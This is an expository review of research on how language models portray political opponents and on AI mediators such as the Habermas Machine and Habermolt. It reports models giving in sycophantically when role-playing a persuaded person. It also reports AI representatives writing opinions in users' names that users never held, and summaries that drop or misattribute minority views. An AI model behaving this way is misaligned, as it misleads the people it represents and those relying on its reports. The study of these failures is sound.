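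The systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The rest was variation among answers to differently worded prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is poor evidence of a model's usual slant.

A more basic limit of the paired test is that even-handed answers can be equally wrong about both sides. Suppose the system writes that Measure 4's opponents don't care about children and that its supporters don't care what anything costs. If both accounts are equally long, detailed and well argued, they deserve full marks for even-handedness. The same is true if the system replaces both sides' actual reasons with better ones. In survey terms, the test measures only the difference between the errors about each side, so it gives the same result when both errors are 30 points as when both are zero.

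Accurate accounts can also fail when one side has made more factual mistakes or has weaker evidence, because a grader looking for evidence of similar strength might mark a correct pair of answers as uneven. This may explain part of the result on climate change, though Amayuelas and colleagues didn't test for it.

Besides matching answers, Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". None of the evaluation's three criteria measures this, and a grading model's score for it would only be a guess. The evaluation is good at detecting a model that writes an essay for one side and a few bullet points for the other, but someone still has to show the essays to the people they describe to find out whether they recognize and support what is written.

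### When holders disagree or misreport their reasons

Showing an account of a belief to the people who hold it gives a clear result only if they agree. An account of Measure 4's opponents that mentions only income tax would seem right to about half of them and wrong to the rest. Party labels don't solve this problem, because many participants in the study by Stray and colleagues took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. A tester should therefore recruit many holders and report what share of them accept the account, along with what the others believe instead.

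The account also has to leave some beliefs out. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to include with a method called proportionally representative clustering, which goes by how many people hold a view rather than how plausible it sounds. If there are n people and room for k positions, any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views is guaranteed its share of representation.

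Suppose, as before, that 50% of opponents are mistaken about income tax, 30% are worried about the loan and 20% are making excuses. With room for two positions, only the first group is large enough to be guaranteed a place. With room for four, the threshold falls to 25%, and the people worried about the loan qualify too. With room for five, the people making excuses would also qualify. But in practice they would give the same excuses in a survey, and the tester would count them in one of the other groups.

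People can also misreport their reasons without meaning to, because they don't know why they hold a view. To help detect this, the tester could show a random half of the opponents the part of the ballot text that leaves income tax unchanged, then ask all the opponents what the measure does and how they will vote. If income tax was the reason, opposition should fall among those who read the text and believe it. If they believe it and opposition stays the same, the tax was probably not the main reason for most of them, or they had another reason that was enough by itself.

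The tester learns about the group from this, but not about any one voter, who may have been sincere. If a voter still opposes the measure after reading the text, the mediator can report both facts: "She said that she opposed Measure 4 because it would raise her income tax. She now accepts that it won't, and she still opposes it." The neighbour may conclude that the tax was an excuse. The mediator should ask the voter before writing that it was, because she may have had a second reason all along that nobody asked about.

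## How accurately do models describe what political opponents believe?

Language models usually identify correctly which way each party leans, but they tend to overstate how far apart the parties are and how alike each party's members are. People make the same mistakes about their opponents. In the most direct comparison, models exaggerated more than people did, but those models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on current ones. Newer models still exaggerate on related tasks. They are also barely better than chance at predicting whether an argument will change a particular person's mind.

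### How wrong people are about each other

*The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), a report for the organisation More in Common, describes a survey of 2,100 Americans in the week of the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans each said whether they agreed with a different set of seven statements, then estimated what percentage of the other party agreed with the statements in that party's set. On average, they thought 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30% did.

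More in Common calls a view "extreme" if the other party would see it that way, such as denying that racism still exists in America. Democrats guessed that 52% of Republicans thought properly controlled immigration could be good for the country, when 85% did. Republicans guessed that 48% of Democrats rejected the claim that most police are bad people, when 85% did. But Democrats were almost exactly right about how many Republicans considered Donald Trump a flawed person, guessing 47% when 48% did.

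Some of this gap may come from people guessing "about half" when they don't know. On every statement, each party's average guess fell between 37% and 54%. Someone who always answered "50%" would have underestimated the moderation of Republicans by 16 percentage points and of Democrats by 21, compared with actual gaps of 19 and 27. Such guessing would also explain why the people least engaged in politics did best, a result Yudkin and colleagues take as evidence that the errors don't come only from difficulty with estimating.

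Guessing can't explain the errors of the most partisan groups, though. The most committed progressives thought 33% of Republicans held mainstream views, when 66% did, and the most committed conservatives were about as wrong about Democrats. More in Common's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* reports an even larger error from a later survey, in which 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from the past, but Democrats guessed that only 35% would.

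People are also wrong about what the other side thinks of them. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other equally, but each thought the other side's hostility was about twice as strong as it was. Strong liberals and strong conservatives exaggerated this hostility most. The study used a representative sample of 1,056 people and a larger one followed over time. *The Divide Between Political Parties Feels Big*, written by members of the research team for Behavioral Scientist, gives an example about border policy. On a scale from 0 (completely closed borders) to 100 (completely open), Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61, but both parties imagined a gap about twice that size.

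The main objection is that the form of the question produces some of the exaggeration. Most studies ask where the average Democrat or Republican stands, and people may answer with the first example that comes to mind. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024) had people place 20 tokens, each representing an imaginary party member, along an 11-point scale for questions about abortion, border control and guns. In their representative sample, neither party overestimated how extreme the other was on average. People made a larger error about variety, since opinions within each party varied more than twice as much as they thought. They were about as wrong about their own party as about the other.

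Dias and colleagues also compared the two kinds of question in an online convenience sample. People who gave a single number for each party put the parties 5.7 to 6.4 points apart, while people who placed tokens put them 4.8 to 5.2 points apart. The real gap was 3.0 to 3.7 points. So the single-number question accounts for part of the exaggeration, but a good deal remained in that sample when people placed tokens instead. The objection applies less to Yudkin and colleagues, who asked for percentages rather than a typical member's position.

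### Where language models place the parties

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) asked six models where each party stood on ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. One question uses a scale from 1, for a government health insurance plan, to 7, for private insurance. Voters had already placed themselves on the scale and guessed where each party stood, and the paper compared the models' answers with both.

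They measured exaggeration with a number γ, defined by

predicted Republican average = R + γ(R − D),

where R and D are the average positions that Republican and Democratic voters gave for themselves. If γ is 0, the prediction is correct. If it is 1, the prediction overshoots by the whole distance between the parties. The last column below shows what each γ would mean on a question where Democrats average 3.0 and Republicans 4.5:

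| Who is guessing | γ | Where they would place Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 7.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 7.0 |

If a guesser exaggerates the Democrats' position as much as the Republicans', the gap ratio (the imagined difference between the parties divided by the real difference) is 1 + 2γ. This ratio is about 1.9 for people, close to the doubling that Moore-Berg and colleagues found, and about 4.3 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

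For several of the models, γ varied more from question to question than its average differed between the best and worst models. The ranking also changed on a questionnaire about moral values, where Qwen2.5 exaggerated most and Llama 3 8B tended to understate how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority. So the study is good evidence that these models exaggerated, but weak evidence about which exaggerated most.

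The comparison is also mismatched, because the models placed "the Republican Party" and the researchers scored the answer against where Republican *voters* placed themselves. A party's politicians and platform may well be further from the centre than its voters, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be an accurate description of the party. The human guessers were also asked about the party, so the finding that models exaggerated more than people is more reliable than the measured size of either error. A mediator could easily make the same mistake if it described the voter's opinion of Measure 4 from her party's official statement, and it might attribute to her a position that only the party's leaders hold.

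### Do distinctive opinions get too much weight?

Jeoung and colleagues explain the exaggeration by the *representativeness heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common a trait is in a group by how well it sets the group apart. For example, people overestimate how many Irish people have red hair. Only about 10% do, but that is far more than the world average of less than 2%. A trait's representativeness is the ratio

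P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group).

Suppose that 50% of Measure 4's opponents and 25% of its supporters think it raises income tax, while 4% of opponents and 0.5% of supporters want to close the public schools. Opponents are then twice as likely as supporters to hold the belief about tax, and eight times as likely to want the schools closed. A system that described the typical opponent by the view with the higher ratio would portray someone who wants to close the schools, even though 96% of opponents don't.

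The account is plausible, but the study's test of it is weak. Jeoung and colleagues calculated how much weight each model's predictions gave to the most representative answers, and found a positive weight for most models. But their formula gives a positive weight whenever a model exaggerates a difference, whatever the reason. A better test would be to check whether models exaggerate most on the questions where the ratio is highest.

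The researchers also tried three prompts that might reduce the effect. One explained the heuristic before the question, one showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revision, and one only asked for reasons. They measured the result with κ, the ratio the model implied for a party's most distinctive answer, divided by the share of the party that really gave that answer. A high κ means that the model made too much of something few members believe. These are the results on the ANES questions:

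| Model | No help | Heuristic explained | Asked to revise | Asked for reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 43 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 41 | 19 |
| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 14 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 12 | 9 |

All three prompts helped the first four models a great deal. Asking for reasons worked about as well as explaining the heuristic, so a warning about stereotypes may not be what matters. Today's reasoning models might already get this benefit, but the study didn't include any. A low κ doesn't guarantee accuracy. The survey answers themselves had a κ of about 18, and the last two models were already below that without the prompts.

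### Newer models

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on recent models, though it uses a different task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models answered survey questions as particular people, described by their age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Chen, Zhu and Zheng then calculated how much of the variation in the answers each characteristic explained. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to about 67% in the models' answers. Larger models did no better than the smallest one, and often did worse.

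The jump from 1.5% to 67% exaggerates the error, because the explained share of variation grows with the square of the difference between groups. If 60% of one party and 40% of an equally large party answer yes to a yes-or-no question, party explains 4% of the variation. If a model predicts 90% and 10%, party explains 64%. The model has made the gap four times as large and the explained share sixteen times as large. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times as large as they are, which is easier to compare with the human results. People's errors are at the lower end of that range.

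On a yes-or-no question, a model that exaggerates the difference between parties usually also "flattens" them by making their members seem too alike, although the study presents its result as the opposite of this more familiar complaint. If a model reports 90% agreement within a party when the true figure is 60%, it moves that party away from the other and hides most of the disagreement inside it. Dias and colleagues found that people also see opponents as too alike. This matters for a mediator because a neighbour who thinks all opponents agree has little reason to ask the voter what she thinks.

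*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found too little variety in the answers of three recent open-weight models, GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. On an item about strong leaders, the models' answers varied only 32–46% as much as people's. Answers from a random forest, a conventional statistical method, varied even less, at 20%. A method that gives its best guess for each person will nearly always produce less variety than real people do, so the problem isn't unique to language models. The lack of variety becomes misleading when someone presents a set of best guesses as a description of the group.

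The errors can also be larger for one party. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict individual Americans' answers to a question about vaccine safety. This was the average error, in points on the answer scale:

| Model | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 |
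| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions also leaned furthest towards scepticism, so it probably overestimated many Republicans' doubts about vaccines. This result comes from only one question, and the differences between groups were smaller on another.

An exaggerated description can still be more accurate than what a person already believes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers asked 500 partisans about their own environmental attitudes and those of the other party, then put the same questions to chatbots playing a Democrat and a Republican. Both chatbots gave more extreme answers than the real partisans, but the Republican chatbot's answers were still much closer to Republicans' actual attitudes than Democrats' guesses were. Republicans guessed Democrats' attitudes more accurately, so they had less to learn. Jeoung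 and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model exaggerated more than people did. The two studies used different models, topics and wording, and none of this research shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

### Speaking as a member or as an outsider

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models given only a demographic label, such as "a Republican voter", tend to answer as outsiders imagine the group would rather than as its members do. This error differs from exaggeration because outsiders can also miss what a group cares about or get its reasons wrong. A model acting as a mediator has only such a label when it knows someone's party and little else.

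Kang and colleagues tried to address this problem by giving models life stories. A model answered a series of open-ended interview questions as an invented person, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or made no sense. This produced about 40,000 life stories, often thousands of words long. The researchers then matched the invented people to real survey respondents by demographics and had models continue each story by answering survey questions.

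One test was whether the personas would misjudge the other party as real people do. Kang and colleagues used Moore-Berg and colleagues' questions and measured the gap between how one party rated the two parties and how the other party *thought* it had rated them. For Republicans, the gap among real people was 1.18 points. The personas' gaps were:

| Model | Given demographic facts only | Given a life story |
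| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2.92 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.77 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.50 | 1.06 |

Real partisans expected the other party to like them less than it did. Models given only demographic facts produced results ranging from nearly four times this gap to a gap in the opposite direction. With life stories, four of the five models came fairly close to the real gap. Longer stories and removing contradictions also helped. But on another survey, about how moral or intelligent people considered each party, personas with life stories were still less hostile than real partisans. GPT-4o, using a different method, came closer to the average hostility, but its answers varied so little that the standardised difference between the parties was over 50% too large.

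These are older models, and all except GPT-4o had no post-training. Kang and colleagues chose such models because they think post-training pushes different people's voices towards a single cautious one. The assistants people use might therefore benefit less from life stories. The life stories are also invented, so the results show how well a group of personas matches a group of people but provide little evidence about any one person.

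A persona can accurately reproduce a person's false belief about her political opponents. Suppose a voter wrongly thinks that Measure 4's supporters despise people like her. An accurate simulation of her would say that they do. That answer is useful if a neighbour asks what she thinks of the supporters, but it would be a serious mistake to use it as a description of them.

In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability, predicting the politics of people's social contacts. They gave five models descriptions of 100 real survey respondents and had each persona choose friends from among the others. They compared the politics of these friends with what the respondents had said about their own friends and family. The two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2.5 72B gave people too many contacts from their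 own party and too few from the other, by more than one point on a five-point scale in the worst case. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, mostly gave people too few Republican contacts, even when the persona was a Republican. The size and direction of the errors also depended on the social group.

A check on the whole network would have missed these errors, because networks with almost the same overall degree of political sorting could surround the same person with quite different people. Part of the excess separation may come from the comparison with the survey, which asked about friends *or family*, since people don't choose their relatives. All five models are also old now.

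*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated Swiss lawmakers from records up to 2023 and had the simulations rate party press releases about later legislation. The researchers compared these ratings with ratings that a model derived from the same lawmakers' actual speeches about that legislation. The correlation between the two sets was 0.68 for Social Democrats and 0.54 for Greens. The researchers couldn't rule out that some parties are better represented in the training data.

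### Predicting one person's change of mind

A mediator mostly deals with individuals, and a group average gives little information about them. In the study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, none of the models predicted individual Americans' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method. But a few demographic facts are poor evidence about anyone, and a person's own words should be much better evidence.

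In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. The models read the post and one reply at a time. In one version, they played the poster and said whether the reply had changed their view. In the other, they predicted as an outside observer whether it had changed the poster's view.

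In the role-play version, the models' agreement with the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, these scores correspond to being right about 54% to 59% of the time. GPT-5.5, the most recent model, did best, but not by much. The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the posters, so combining their votes would probably not help much.

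Role-play and outside prediction went wrong in different directions. All eight models predicted fewer changes of mind as observers than they did when playing the poster. The shift was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Playing the poster | Predicting as an observer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly said the reply changed the poster's mind | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Wrongly said it didn't | 8.0% | 38.2% |
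| All errors | 45.6% | 46.8% |

Changing the viewpoint almost exactly reversed the model's errors and left their total about the same. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model playing the poster gives in to the argument it is shown, much as a sycophantic model gives in to a user. A model playing an observer isn't the one being argued with, and seems to assume by default that people don't change their minds.

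The models also responded to different features of the arguments than the posters did. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the posters but less likely to persuade the models, which were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters, compared with an average of 24% for the models. That comparison rests on only about 60 replies, roughly 1% of the total.

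The study did not have people make the same predictions, so it is hard to say how bad these scores are. The models' only information about each poster was the post itself, and a person with the same information might not do much better. Some of the labels are also unreliable, since a reply that failed at first may have persuaded the poster later in the conversation. A fairer test would include human predictions and give the models some of each poster's earlier writing.

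For now, an AI mediator shouldn't rely on its own guess about whether the ballot text would change the voter's mind. If it role-plays the voter, it may conclude that she is easily persuaded, and if it predicts her reaction as an observer, it may conclude that she is stubborn and not show her the text. It can avoid both mistakes by showing her the text and asking whether it changes her mind.

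## What happens to each side's beliefs when an AI mediates a political dispute?

A mediation can change how a belief looks to the other side even if the person who holds it never changes her mind. Suppose the voter and a neighbour who supports Measure 4 each write privately to an AI mediator, which summarises their views, looks for common ground and shows both of them the result. Each stage has its own typical error:

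| Stage | Possible error | What could happen to the voter's belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She states it | Incomplete or strategic statement | She writes only "vote no", or exaggerates to pull a compromise her way |
| The mediator summarises it | Distortion | "My income tax will go up" becomes "she is concerned about costs" |
| The mediator combines it with other people's views | Omission or blending | The tax disappears into a sentence about "responsible funding" |
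| The mediator shows the result to the neighbour | Misattribution | The neighbour takes the compromise for what she believes |

The neighbour sees only the final text and can't tell which of these errors, if any, produced it. Most research on AI mediation has measured how much people like the final text, so researchers know much less about the earlier stages.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-studied AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. Most took part in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talk to each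 other. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts many candidate "group statements" from these opinions.
3. Another model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The participants then rank the most successful candidates themselves.
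5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule picks the candidate that beats every other candidate head to head, if there is one. Suppose five people discuss Measure 4, and the system has drafted three candidates:

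- A: "Measure 4 is a good way to pay for school repairs."
- B: "Measure 4 will raise income tax, and voters should reject it."
- C: "The schools need repairs, and voters deserve to know what they will cost."

| People | Predicted ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Two supporters | A, C, B |
| Two opponents | B, C, A |
| One undecided person | C, A, B |

C beats A by three votes to two, because the opponents and the undecided person all prefer it, and it beats B by the same margin. C therefore wins, although four of the five people would have preferred something else. It also leaves out income tax, which is the opponents' only reason for voting no.

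To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, offering a generous bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs and had no critiques to work from. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view. So people liked the machine's statements better, but there is no good evidence that the machine represented people's views more faithfully than an amateur did.

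The critiques improved the statements. In the three main groups of participants, people chose the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. They might have favoured the revised statements only because they came after more effort, so in another experiment everyone wrote critiques but only one version of the machine received them. People still ranked that version's statements higher.

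### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues also measured how far each group statement leaned towards the majority or the minority. They converted every opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used those numbers to place it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated how much weight each side's position needed for the weighted average to match the group statement's position.

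The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first statement was also 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. For example, if opponents of Measure 4 are the minority, and we score supporters as +1 and opponents as −1, the first statement would score 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The revised statement would still favour the measure, but less strongly.

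This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply ignore the smaller side. But the line shows only how far a text is for or against something. "We support Measure 4 if the state limits its debt" and "We support Measure 4, though some of us fear a rise in income tax" could have the same position on it, even if only one reports what the voter believes.

### Do participants change their minds?

Groups were less divided after using the machine. Each group's score was the percentage on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. There was no such change when other participants read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator.

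The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake. If three of five people wrongly think that Measure 4 raises income tax, the group statement may well include the claim, and the other two may come to accept it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. They also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The shift might reflect better reasoning, but the participants had no new evidence except each other's views.

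Participants' reports about their own views are harder to interpret. In 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed, yet in 67% they chose the group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 27% of rounds, participants reported no change but still preferred the group statement. The AI may have expressed their view better than they had, or they may have liked a balanced paragraph without checking closely whether it matched what they believed.

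### Why everyone can accept a statement that nobody believes

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by the developers, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding it as a deep personal belief. A buyer and a seller may both accept a price that neither thinks is right. Similarly, the voter can accept statement C as a fair result of the discussion, or as something harmless to agree on before the argument continues.

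If everybody accepts a statement S, it doesn't follow that anyone believes S (Bₐ S), still less that anyone votes because of it. The machine widens this gap by selecting statements that both sides will endorse. Supporters of Measure 4 won't endorse the voter's belief about income tax, so the machine leaves out the belief that the neighbour most needs to know about.

A group statement can avoid this by reporting the disagreement. The 2026 assessment includes statements of the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees about Y" as a kind of common ground, and these could be accurate about everyone. The phrase "we believe", which the machine has often used, is riskier because it attributes a belief to each member of the group when the only evidence is that they ranked the statement highly.

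The assessment lists several other ways the machine could misrepresent people. The reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. Participants may misstate their opinions to influence the result. In large groups, the statements might become bland or include opinions that nobody expressed, and no human could easily check a statement against a thousand opinions. To reduce these errors, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the model's predictions about them, and adding a "side-deliberation" in which participants challenge factual claims and add sources.

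One proposal for large groups is to work in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, then across the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level, which is an advantage. But if 100 residents share an unusual view and sit one to a table, and every table's statement leaves out its one dissenter, the view disappears after the first layer, even though a tenth of the residents hold it.

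Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. In a letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may trust such a mediator because it seems objective, even though its output depends on design choices such as the ranking method (MINT Lab, *Letter in Science (2025)*). Someone who thinks the machine has neutrally discovered the group's opinion may be less likely to object when it has left out their own.

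### Whose views a summary loses

Endorsement can't show whether a summary is faithful, so other researchers have compared summaries with the original opinions. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, and five language models summarised them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated how well one of the summaries represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

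To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on US tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways. One was to ask people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The other was to have a program find opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. In both cases, the summaries represented minority views less well:

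| Who counts as the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who think their view is unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose opinion has unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Randomly chosen people, for comparison | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The people who felt alone in their view and the people who made unusual arguments were mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Some who felt alone had written something quite common, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. Many who made unusual arguments didn't know the arguments were unusual. A mediator therefore can't protect minority views just by asking who feels outnumbered.

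The gaps are small, and part of them may come from the judge. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, though the general-purpose models did far worse. A judge trained mostly on common opinions may be worse at recognising a rare one in a summary. A short summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave some out, so a lower score for rare opinions isn't necessarily unfair. The summary becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a complete list of what people think.

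### Who said what

In a dispute, a summary must also attach each belief to the right person. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show with a toy debate that a common automatic measure of summary quality nearly ignores this. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that this is a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of the words in two texts. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the whole summary, and then separately to what the summary attributes to each speaker:

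| Summary | Score for the whole text | Score speaker by speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate, but in different words | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When a summary is scored as a whole, swapping John's and Paul's positions lowers the score less than rewording them accurately. When each speaker is scored separately, the accurate paraphrase scores higher than the swapped summary, but only slightly. The speaker-by-speaker method is better at comparing groups of speakers than at deciding whether a particular summary is right.

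Cunningham and colleagues examined five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Another model extracted everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech. Speaking order had the largest effect on how well a speaker was represented. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured late ones and often left out people in the middle. GPT-5 was the least biased by speaking order.

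The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less well, especially when Claude models wrote them, and speakers of less widely used languages were represented worst. This was true even when the models were given official English translations, so part of the loss may have happened in translation or in the scoring. Claude's and Phi-4's summaries included more of what left-of-centre politicians had said than of what right-of-centre politicians had said. The problem was mainly omission, with less evidence that the models attributed statements to right-of-centre speakers that they hadn't made.

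Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not remove the bias towards early or late speakers. That bias fell greatly when the models first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the summaries by theme. The differences between languages and parties remained, but a mediator should probably still summarise the voter's message on its own before it reads anyone else's.

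### AI representatives

In the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website that instead gives each user an AI representative, which interviews them, keeps notes on their views and joins debates while they are away. In each debate, the representative writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible consensus statements, some of which representatives wrote. The user can edit any of this afterwards.

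This adds another stage at which a belief can change, because the representative may have to guess what its user thinks about a topic they never discussed. Low and colleagues found signs that these guesses reflect the language model's own habits. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of opinions within a debate was 0.745 when representatives wrote them from their notes and 0.649 when they first interviewed the user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", which is unlikely to have happened by chance. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and varied opinions aren't necessarily accurate.

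Low and colleagues relied on users to correct such errors, but only 8 of the 91 users whose representatives had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but it is more likely that most never looked, since the platform's main reminder was a weekly email. Representatives applied corrections to future debates but left their earlier opinions unchanged. The platform also couldn't distinguish a user fixing a representative's mistake from a user who had changed their mind, so its records didn't show whether the original opinion was accurate when the representative wrote it.

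The researchers also report a trade-off between consensus statements that representatives recognise as their own and statements specific enough to act on. This is plausible, since a specific proposal gives people more to object to, but the evidence is mixed. Two language models, rather than the users themselves, judged whether a statement represented each user better than a standard summary did. When the statement was written to be as specific as possible, one model answered yes 26% of the time and the other 87% of the time.

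Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) object to this kind of delegation in principle. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that AI should help citizens find information, express themselves and understand each other, but that citizens must do the deliberating themselves because its benefits come from taking part. Habermolt's results add a practical objection, because people who aren't present can't notice when they have been misquoted.

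### Hearing the reasons behind a position

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to teach people to find common ground themselves. An AI interviewer talked with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic workers first. A user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each of the 90 would support it. The user can then click on a person and hear a few clips from their interview that explain the predicted position.

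The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to use either the full system or a version that showed only the predicted levels of support. Students with the full system rated themselves higher on understanding other people's perspectives (5.60 compared with 4.72), and their policies acknowledged other views more often (0.59 out of 1 compared with 0.31). But both groups reached about the same predicted support, 70–75%. One student who saw only the support levels described making a policy more neutral by adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". People can therefore raise predicted support without learning why anyone disagrees, and a mediator that selects for endorsement might do the same.

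The system uses real recordings to illustrate positions that a model has predicted. The model's predictions matched what the interviewees had said about the two original policies 82% of the time, but the researchers didn't test its accuracy on the policies that students wrote. When a prediction is wrong, the system still looks for clips that support it. A listener would hear a real person apparently arguing for a position the speaker doesn't hold, which is more convincing than a mistaken summary and harder to detect.

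### A dispute between a buyer and a seller

The studies so far kept the two sides apart, but in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), the mediator joined a live argument. In the scenario, a buyer thinks an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. A person played the seller in all 164 disputes, and GPT-4o played an angry buyer. GPT-5 mediated some of the disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

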